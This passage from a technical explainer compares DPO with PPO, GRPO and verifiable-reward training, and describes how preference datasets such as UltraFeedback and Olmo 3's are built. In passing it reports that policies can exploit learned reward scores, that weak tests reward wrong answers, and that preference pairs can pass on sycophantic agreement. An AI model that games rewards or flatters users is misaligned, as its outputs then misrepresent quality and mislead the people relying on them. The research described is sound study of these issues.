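They also argue that a DPO policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a DPO policy has to learn the Q-values described in the previous section, which mix the reward with the reference model's likely continuations. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. In a two-token task where the reward for the first token depends on only k of its d features, they prove that the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n,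 where n is the number of comparisons, while the rate for DPO is d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d.

This advantage requires an estimator that exploits the small number of relevant features, and the version that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee. The theorem also doesn't extend directly to answers of three or more tokens. In the paper's experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, though, an ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

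### A reference model that favours the rejected answer

The previous section described a pair for which the reference model gave the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that such pairs break the link between the two methods. Let g be a model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. A positive g means that the model favours the preferred answer. From the formula for the optimal policy,

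g* = g_ref + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

Their condition is that g* must be positive for every pair in the dataset, or equivalently

g_ref > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β

with r the true reward. In the example g_ref is −20, so at β = 0.1 the condition holds only if the reward gap exceeds 2, which means people would choose the preferred answer more than 88% of the time.

DPO's loss depends on g − g_ref, not on g, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. In the previous section's example, training raised g only from −20 to −8, which cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.26. The updates also weaken as the margin grows. When the two answers became equally likely, the margin would be 2 and the weight on the pair would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. From a starting gap of −47, the weight would have fallen to 0.009. Yang and colleagues conclude that policies can get stuck while they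 still favour the rejected answer.

Their theorem also states that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective if and only if the condition holds. The "only if" part doesn't follow from their proof. Suppose the true reward gap in the example is 1, so that people choose the preferred answer 73% of the time. RLHF's optimum is then g* = −20 + 10 = −10, which leaves the rejected answer about 22,000 times more likely than the preferred one. If the dataset also contains the 27% of judgements that go the other way, the DPO loss has its minimum at a margin of 1, which also gives g = −10, so the two methods agree even though the condition fails.

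The proof reaches a different result because it counts only the comparisons that the preferred answer won. A larger margin always lowers the loss on those comparisons, whether or not the condition holds. According to the paper's appendix, the algebra behind DPO works whatever the sign of g*. The condition does identify when the KL penalty is strong enough to make the optimal policy contradict the label, for RLHF as well as DPO.

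That may be common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term added only 0.2 to g_ref on average, while g_ref had a standard deviation of 47, so the figure is close to the share of pairs for which the reference model already gave the rejected answer a higher probability. Length probably explains part of this, since longer answers usually have lower total log-probabilities. At this β, 0.2 implies a reward gap of only 0.02, which would mean that people's choices were almost random. The reward scores may instead be on a different scale from Bradley-Terry rewards, in which case the true share could be lower.

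Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average g to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is

−log σ(margin − γ · (1 / π_ref(y_w | x) + 1 / π_ref(y_l | x)))

The subtracted term keeps the weight high for longer. If the term equals 3 in the example, the weight is 0.73 instead of 0.12 when the answers become equally likely. A large enough γ has been shown to make the optimal policy favour the preferred answer in every training pair. The formula needs rescaling for long answers, because the probability of a 200-token answer can be around 10⁻⁶⁰ and its reciprocal would be far larger than the other terms.

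With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for long answers, was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap widened when the researchers deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then scored between 15% and 17%, and CPO between 24% and 28%.

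These results are better evidence that CPO works than that the explanation for it is correct. In another test, the researchers replaced every negative g_ref with zero before running DPO, which removes the problem they describe. That version scored 23.9% against CPO's 34.0%, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something else. CPO is also no closer to RLHF than DPO is. It changes the objective so that the labels can outweigh the reference model, which is useful only if the labels are reliable.

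### Answers that no comparison reaches

Even a fully flexible policy learns only from the answers in its dataset. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how much of the output space the comparisons must cover. They assume the compared answers come from the reference model and measure coverage by the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). Global coverage means this ratio stays below some constant C for every possible policy and every answer. Local coverage requires a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

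DPO can fail without global coverage. Suppose there are three answers, the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, and people like the first two equally. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the first two have equal probabilities. The policy could give them 0.45 each and the third 0.10, or give them 0.05 each and the third 0.90. No comparison involves the third answer, so the loss does not depend on its probability. Both policies have infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is supposed to penalise that divergence.

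RLHF avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the policy, so the penalty rises as soon as the policy starts to produce the third answer. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. The best policy must do at least as well as the unchanged reference model, whose penalty is zero, so β times its KL divergence can be at most 2R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence can't exceed 20. RLHF therefore needs coverage only for policies within that limit. The sampling requires no new human labels, but the scores must be bounded, because a reward model that gave the third answer an unlimited score would push RLHF towards that answer too.

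Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. For both methods, the shortfall from the optimum is guaranteed to be at most proportional to C√ε, where C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant for RLHF. The local constant is never larger than the global one.

For language models the global constant is enormous. A policy that always wrote one particular 200-token answer, with a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ under the reference model, would have a ratio of about 10⁶⁰. The local constant can also be very large, but Song and colleagues assume that it is reasonable. They don't know whether RLHF needs local coverage. The KL penalty is infinite only if the reference model gives some answers a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax does not do. If the reference model gave the third answer a probability of 10⁻¹² instead, moving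 10% of the probability there would give a KL divergence of about 2.4.

Gopalan and colleagues also object that the counterexample shows only that a bad policy can have a low error, and doesn't show that DPO training would find it. Their own example shows that coverage isn't enough either. The reference model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, so C is only 3, but DPO still fails. This is consistent with the guarantee, which requires a small ε, because no value of θ makes the implicit reward accurate in this example.

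Based on this theory, Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to address the problem. It keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty measured on unlabelled samples from the current policy. On Reddit summaries, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. HyPO needs no reward model or critic, but it must generate text during training. It still scored below published PPO results on the summaries, so the incomplete coverage of DPO's KL penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between DPO and RLHF.

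In practice, a network's shared parameters fill some of the gaps in coverage. Song and colleagues simulated 100 answers, with comparisons among only 50 of them. They described each answer by 16 features and built both the reward and the policy from those features. DPO and online reinforcement learning each raised the probability of the best answer, which was not in the data. They then removed the features, giving each of 500 answers its own parameter, and compared only half of the answers. DPO now shifted probability towards the unseen half, regardless of those answers' rewards. Shared parameters also pushed answer 2 in the wrong direction in the misspecification example. Whether they help depends on whether answers that the network treats as similar also have similar rewards, and none of these theorems can be used to determine this for a large language model.

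## Choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning

No theorem yet predicts which method will work better for a particular language model, so the choice depends on experiments. The first experiments favoured DPO. From 2024, researchers who tuned reinforcement learning more carefully usually found that it outperformed DPO, slightly on general benchmarks and by a wide margin on programming.

### The 2023 experiments

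Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews. The researchers used a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward, which let them plot reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL, even when PPO used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

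In the second task, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures lowered PPO's win rate much more than DPO's. When people compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4, making the same comparison, preferred DPO's 54% of the time if the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% if it didn't. The models then summarised news articles, which neither had trained on, and DPO won 36% of its comparisons and PPO won 26%.

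For the third task, single-turn dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model from a well-known source, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they had a fine-tuned model write 128 answers and used a reward model to pick the best one. DPO did about as well or better without the extra sampling.

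These PPO baselines were probably weak. In the sentiment task, PPO with the true reward was maximising exactly the trade-off that the plot measured, so no method should have beaten it if training had reached the optimum. DPO did beat it, which suggests that PPO stopped well short of that optimum. The dialogue task included no successful PPO model, so the only other comparison was on summaries, where DPO had a modest lead over one PPO setup. DPO may also have had room to improve, since Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned β.

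### Comparisons with better-tuned PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* how much PPO depends on its settings. After supervised fine-tuning, Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of introductory problems in the APPS programming dataset within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%, and a team that stopped there would have concluded that PPO damages the model. Normalising the advantages brought the rate back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

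They then compared the tuned version with DPO and with repeated DPO. In repeated DPO, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and another round of training follows. They started from Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and from Code Llama 34B for programming.

| Task and measure | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
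| Safety data, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

GPT-4 also preferred PPO's dialogue answers to DPO's by 42% to 30%, and called the rest ties.

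DPO reached its safety score only after extra fine-tuning and data filtering. Starting from a model fine-tuned on general instructions, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but this last step made the answers much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without the extra fine-tuning or filtering.

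In the programming results, DPO and PPO differed in training data as well as method. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, while PPO trained by running its own programs against the tests. The DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data. On APPS, repeated DPO used five of the model's own programs per problem and added a correct solution from the dataset when all five failed, but it still ended below the SFT model. PPO also needed a capable starting model. With Code Llama 7B, it solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for the SFT model.

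Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader test and found a smaller difference. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on the same five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 examples, and averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. It beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

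The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and several datasets left the model below the 56.8 it had scored after SFT. Unlike DPO, PPO can also improve a model by training on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, PPO raised accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46% to 62%. A larger reward model barely improved results on the other benchmarks.

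DPO training took 9 hours on a pod of Google's TPU chips. PPO took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, and more than 95% of PPO's training time went to generating text. Larger generation batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO had scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO's lead shrank from 0.7 points to 0.1.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, left out PPO and used the same loss, IPO, a close relative of DPO, for both offline and online training. For offline training, they used a fixed set of comparisons. For online training, they fitted a preference model to those comparisons, then used it to label new pairs of answers from the current policy. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter "gold" model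 stood in for human judges, as in the over-optimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat, and it usually did better at the same KL divergence. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so the tuning favoured offline training.

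### Comparisons with GRPO

Many comparisons since 2025 use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. Before the division, the correct answers therefore have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The group average replaces PPO's critic, so there is one less network to train.

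The results depend heavily on the task. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the methods on four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, testing each on 200 GSM8K questions. It measured faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the way the model reached its answer. GRPO did better than DPO at 14 billion parameters, but smaller models were unstable.

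*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) found the reverse for a different skill, answering from a supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learnt in training. It compared nine training recipes that started from the same checkpoint. GRPO improved the measure it rewarded but produced only small gains in this skill, SFT produced moderate ones, and DPO came close to the maximum on test questions like those it had trained on. The starting model seldom gave the answer in the text, so GRPO had few successes to reinforce. DPO's preference pairs already contained those answers, so the model didn't need to find them.

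In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on planning, DPO also did slightly better. A language model wrote plans for a separate agent, which completed 21% of its tasks after DPO training and 18% after GRPO.

### Where the gap comes from

Online training seems to do better because its pairs resemble what the policy would write at that point in training. To test whether more varied answers could explain the advantage instead, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. A little shuffling did no harm, but when they shuffled the pairs thoroughly, the result was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, although the policy saw exactly the same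 answers.

Pairs written entirely by a finished online policy made poor training data for the starting model, even though that policy was much stronger. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better. Two findings limit the conclusion, though. With a simpler loss that only imitates the better answer in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online training. And as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, the disadvantage of shuffled data shrank on two of the three tasks tested, while the disadvantage of ordinary offline training shrank more slowly.

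Fresh samples also can't add information about what people want, because the reward model that labels them learnt from the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They proved that, under idealised conditions, DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can express the same set of rewards, but their experiments still showed a gap between the two methods.

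Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both offline and online. Offline, the model learnt from the human comparisons. Online, it wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model chose the best and worst as a new pair. The reward model had the same starting checkpoint and training data as the offline policy. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher. Neither method used PPO, so PPO's update rule can't explain the difference. The gain didn't come just from having more examples either, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.

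A separate reward model does seem to be the better judge. Swamy and colleagues found that it was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on held-out comparisons and better at choosing the best of several new summaries. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern, with training accuracies of roughly 70–90% for their preference models and at most about 70% for offline policies used as judges. But a policy's accuracy as a judge is a poor guide to how well it writes. The more accurate offline policies didn't write better answers, and the online policies wrote the best answers even though they judged the original pairs no better than chance.

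Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward model can learn more from the same data because judging is easier to learn than generating, which is also the idea behind Shi and colleagues' result on sparse rewards in the previous section. If the rule for judging is simple, fitting a reward model narrows the search to policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are optimal only for more complicated rules. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as larger ones, which is direct evidence that judging summaries is easy.

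The argument predicts that the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Online training then improved on DPO by about 1 point at most.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know that reference summary, and could then simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

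Both results fit the prediction, but both could have other explanations. A two-word summary leaves the policy little room to move away from its training data. A reward model that never sees the reference summary probably can't predict ROUGE-L well, so training against it would gain little whichever theory is right. The argument also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that summarisation may need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They fairly describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

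### Why checkable tasks moved to reinforcement learning

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on such checks, which removes several of the reasons for choosing DPO. It needs no reward model, so the policy has no learned score to exploit, although tests that miss errors can still reward wrong answers. With GRPO, which also needs no critic, training requires only the policy and a reference model, the same two networks as DPO. By the estimates in the first section, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB for this, compared with 280 GB for PPO's four networks. The main remaining computational burden is generating the answers.

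Reinforcement learning is also likely to bring a larger benefit on programming tasks. A program may be hundreds of tokens long, and any one of them can break it, but running the tests takes moments. If judging is easier than generating, the gap in difficulty should be widest on tasks like this, and Swamy and colleagues expect it to grow for problems that need long-range planning. Xu and colleagues' programming results fit this expectation. Reinforcement learning also tests the new mistakes a model makes as it improves, which a fixed dataset can't contain.

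Reinforcement learning requires a model that already succeeds some of the time. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight answers has only an 8% chance of containing a correct one. In the other 92% of groups, every answer scores zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. SFT or DPO on solutions from elsewhere can raise the success rate first, which is one reason to use these methods before reinforcement learning rather than as alternatives to it.

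### Who uses DPO now

Lambert, a co-author of the 2024 comparison with Tülu 2, lists four recent families of open models that use DPO:

| Model | Release or report | Role of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | July 2025 | After SFT, on written-out reasoning |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | November 2025 | After SFT, on written-out reasoning |
| LFM2 (Liquid AI) | November 2025 (technical report) | A length-normalised version on partly fresh data, before a final RLVR stage |
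| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | Combined with a loss that classifies single answers as good or bad, on data scored by a reward model |

Olmo 3's instruction-following model also goes through reinforcement learning after DPO. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, retrained the 7-billion-parameter version with two passes through the SFT data, then one pass of DPO on eight GPUs, then 450 steps of GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

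Lambert calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". In his view, most laboratories have enough engineers to use methods with higher peak performance, which would explain why DPO seldom comes up in discussions of the most capable models. He thinks DPO works best in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner recipes. Lambert is an experienced practitioner, but no controlled experiment on current frontier models has tested his judgement.

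Some smaller teams have chosen DPO over GRPO because it was easier to run. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on a language model for statistics, reports trying GRPO first and abandoning it as unstable and complex. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO then matched or beat two of the GRPO runs on all three benchmarks. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026), working with four A100 processors, used repeated rounds of Step-DPO, which applies preference pairs to individual reasoning steps. It reports that Step-DPO was easier to implement and control than GRPO, whose computational demands limited its use on larger models that write long chains of reasoning.

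### A short decision guide

- With a fixed set of comparisons and a small team, start with DPO. Test several datasets before considering PPO, since the choice of data is likely to change the result more than the choice of method.
- When a program can check the answers, sample a batch from the current model before deciding. If a reasonable share of prompts produce both successes and failures, use reinforcement learning. If almost every attempt fails, train on correct solutions first.
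- For open-ended tasks where DPO has stopped improving the model, train a reward model on the existing comparisons and use it to label fresh answers for another round of DPO. This captures some of the benefit of online training without PPO, and the next section explains how to build such data.
- Move to PPO when a point or two on benchmarks justifies several times the training time, and someone can tune it. Compare every run with the SFT model as well as with DPO, because a badly configured run can end up below both.

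## Building the preference data

Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data can matter far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Building a dataset means choosing prompts, collecting several answers to each, labelling the answers and turning the labels into pairs. Most recipes then filter the pairs, and many fine-tune the starting model on good answers before DPO.

### From four answers to one pair

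UltraFeedback, which several experiments in earlier sections used, follows this procedure with AI labels. *AIR* (2025) describes 63,967 prompts from six sources, including chat and question-answering datasets. Each prompt went to four models from a pool that *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) puts at 17. GPT-4 then scored every answer on four qualities. Suppose the answers to one prompt came out like this:

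| Answer | Instruction following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 240 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 180 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 | 210 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 90 |

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a binarised version of UltraFeedback in which the preferred answer is the one with the highest overall score and the rejected answer is drawn at random from the other three. Here A could be paired with B, C or D, for a score gap of 0.5, 1.25 or 3.0. Pairing A with B is the riskiest, since a slightly different judge could reverse the preference. The copy of the dataset used in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) has 61,135 such pairs.

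*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open Olmo 3 models, describes a stricter rule for AI-judged pairs, in which the rejected answer is always the worst one, here D. The same recipe drops chat pairs whose answers differ in length by more than 100 tokens. A is 150 tokens longer than D, so this prompt would contribute no training pair. Both rules keep only the order of the scores, and a later section covers methods that train on the scores themselves.

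### Human and AI labels

Human labellers are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, as InstructGPT's did. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three people on 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with individual labellers 59.7% of the time on average and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Random guessing among three options would give about 33%. The higher figure for the majority suggests that some of the disagreement came from individual labellers' quirks.

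AI labels are much cheaper. Labelling answers to 271,000 prompts with GPT-4o for Tülu 3, an earlier family of open models, cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tries to cut the cost further by choosing which two answers to each prompt to send to the judge. But the Olmo team found that its own GPT judge had the usual bias towards longer answers.

GPT-4's choices between answers seem to matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them. Ivison and colleagues concluded this after training on UltraFeedback answers from only the dataset's highest-scoring, middle or lowest-scoring models. Varied prompts also helped.

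### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. If a model's own answers are already as good as the preferred ones, training it to imitate them won't help, but DPO on the pairs can still improve it.

In the simplest test, which counted bold headings, preference pairs taught the model whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

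The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback answers written by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 after SFT on the preferred answers, but rose to 64.5 after DPO. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, which raised its average to 64.3. Training it on the same pairs reversed lowered the average to 63.2.

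In the largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data. The original recipe collects answers from strong models, some with over 70 billion parameters, has GPT-4o score them, and pairs the best answer with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every preferred answer and a still smaller model from the same family write every rejected one, without using a judge.

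| Preference data for the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

The 3B Qwen model scores 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train. Generating its data took about 6% of the original computation. Model size was also a good substitute for the judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels, and training on GPT-4o's own labels for the same answers gave an average of 62.9.

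Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. Benchmark scores rose with the gap between the pair's GPT-4o ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before DPO. The probability the student assigned to both answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when both answers are much better than the student's own.

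They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle it makes with the true direction. Let a₀, a_c and a_r be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and a suitably short run in a high-dimensional space improves it with high probability if

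(a_c − a_r) · (1 − a₀²) > a₀ · s

where s measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own error. With cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers and 0.6 for the student, the left side is 0.128. The student therefore improves if s is below 0.21, even though it is already better than both teachers. In high dimensions, errors are usually almost perpendicular, so s is close to zero. A better student has less room for error: if a₀ is 0.9, s must be below 0.04.

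### The Olmo 3 datasets

The Olmo team built two preference datasets on this idea. For its reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers to 200,000 prompts and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, both with their reasoning written out. The team used these two models because too few open models showed their reasoning to supply the varied pool that a judge needs. SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the average score of a 7B development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The 32B model scored 83.2, far above the student, so this did not test weak data, but DPO still improved the student using answers that made it worse under SFT. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher score when it started from the DPO model (74.1) than from the SFT model (71.9), although each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

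The dataset for the models that answer without long reasoning has 259,922 prompts. It combines pairs that prefer a 32B model's answer to a 0.6B model's with pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and it includes 10,000 multi-turn conversations in which only the last reply differs. The team first updated the OLMo 2 recipe with a better judge and newer models, but this brought no improvement. They suspect that nearly all the answers were too good to provide a contrast.

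| Preference data for a 7B development model | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| GPT-judged answers from newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Judged and size-based pairs together | 60.4 |

Combining the two sources raised the average score 2.8 points above that of size-based pairs alone. Nearly 70% of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the evidence that the two sources complement each other is mostly limited to that benchmark.

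### When style gives the label away

If the same two models write every pair, a student can learn to recognise the writer instead of the better answer. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how easily. Suppose a feature such as a bulleted list appears in a share p_c of the preferred model's answers and p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature can guess the label correctly with probability

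½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose one model writes all the preferred answers and uses lists in 70% of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses lists in 20%. Choosing the answer with a list, and guessing at random when both or neither have one, would identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not change this figure. Using many models can, because a model that often uses lists will sometimes write the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one.

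Curci and colleagues took a judged dataset made for OLMo 2 1B and created new versions of it, each with the answers rewritten by a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse on single-pair data. The larger Qwen and Gemma models wrote the longer answer in more than 80% of pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length bias, but on mathematics questions a simple classifier could still separate preferred from rejected answers well using formatting alone, and it separated them perfectly for another pair of models.

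During training, the students also ranked single-pair answers correctly much more often than judged ones, which Curci and colleagues interpret as a sign that they had learned the shortcut. But a wider gap in quality would have the same effect, and the researchers did not remove the style differences to see whether scores recovered. As an indirect test, they drew answers from nine models without a judge. Three of the four students did better with this data than with single pairs (Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points, for example), but the results remained well below those from judged data.

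These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using answers from a single pair of models. The two teams used different student models, generators and prompts, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Answers from a single pair are therefore a cheap first dataset, and judged answers from several models are worth adding when the budget allows.

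Preference pairs can also pass a model's habits on to the student. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that neutral delta-learning pairs can make a student more inclined to agree with whatever the user says. Checking the prompts for bad content would not catch this, so it makes sense to test the preferred model for unwanted habits before building the pairs.

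### Filtering and dataset size

The Olmo recipe filters its data in several ways:

- **Test questions.** It removes training prompts that share at least half of a test question's eight-token sequences.
- **Preferred answers.** It removes those that name another model or its developer, and those on irrelevant topics such as requests for images. It leaves rejected answers alone, since their mistakes may provide a useful contrast.
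- **Length.** Without the 100-token limit, the preferred answer was longer by more than 500 tokens in about a fifth of pairs. The limit lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the 7B model ended up better after reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers made better use of its limited context window.

More pairs do not always help. With size-based pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 examples, while scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept rising. Adding prompts from one field may not improve scores in that field either; extra programming prompts lowered programming scores. The team started with a nearly uniform sample of 100,000 prompts, tested the effect of each field, and then compared nine hand-made mixtures with the original sample. A later section covers another filter, which removes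 pairs whose answers have overly similar internal representations in the model.

### Fine-tuning before DPO

DPO measures every change against the reference model, and the theory works best when that model could plausibly have generated the answers in the data. To bring the model closer to the data, developers commonly run SFT on the preferred answers first and use the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, this step alone made the answers after DPO much safer.

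But the same step can make a model worse if it has already learned from better examples, as happened with Olmo 3 and in Geng and colleagues' tests. One quick check is to run SFT on a sample of the preferred answers and compare benchmark scores before and after. If the scores fall, the original model is the better starting point for DPO.

### The model's own answers or someone else's

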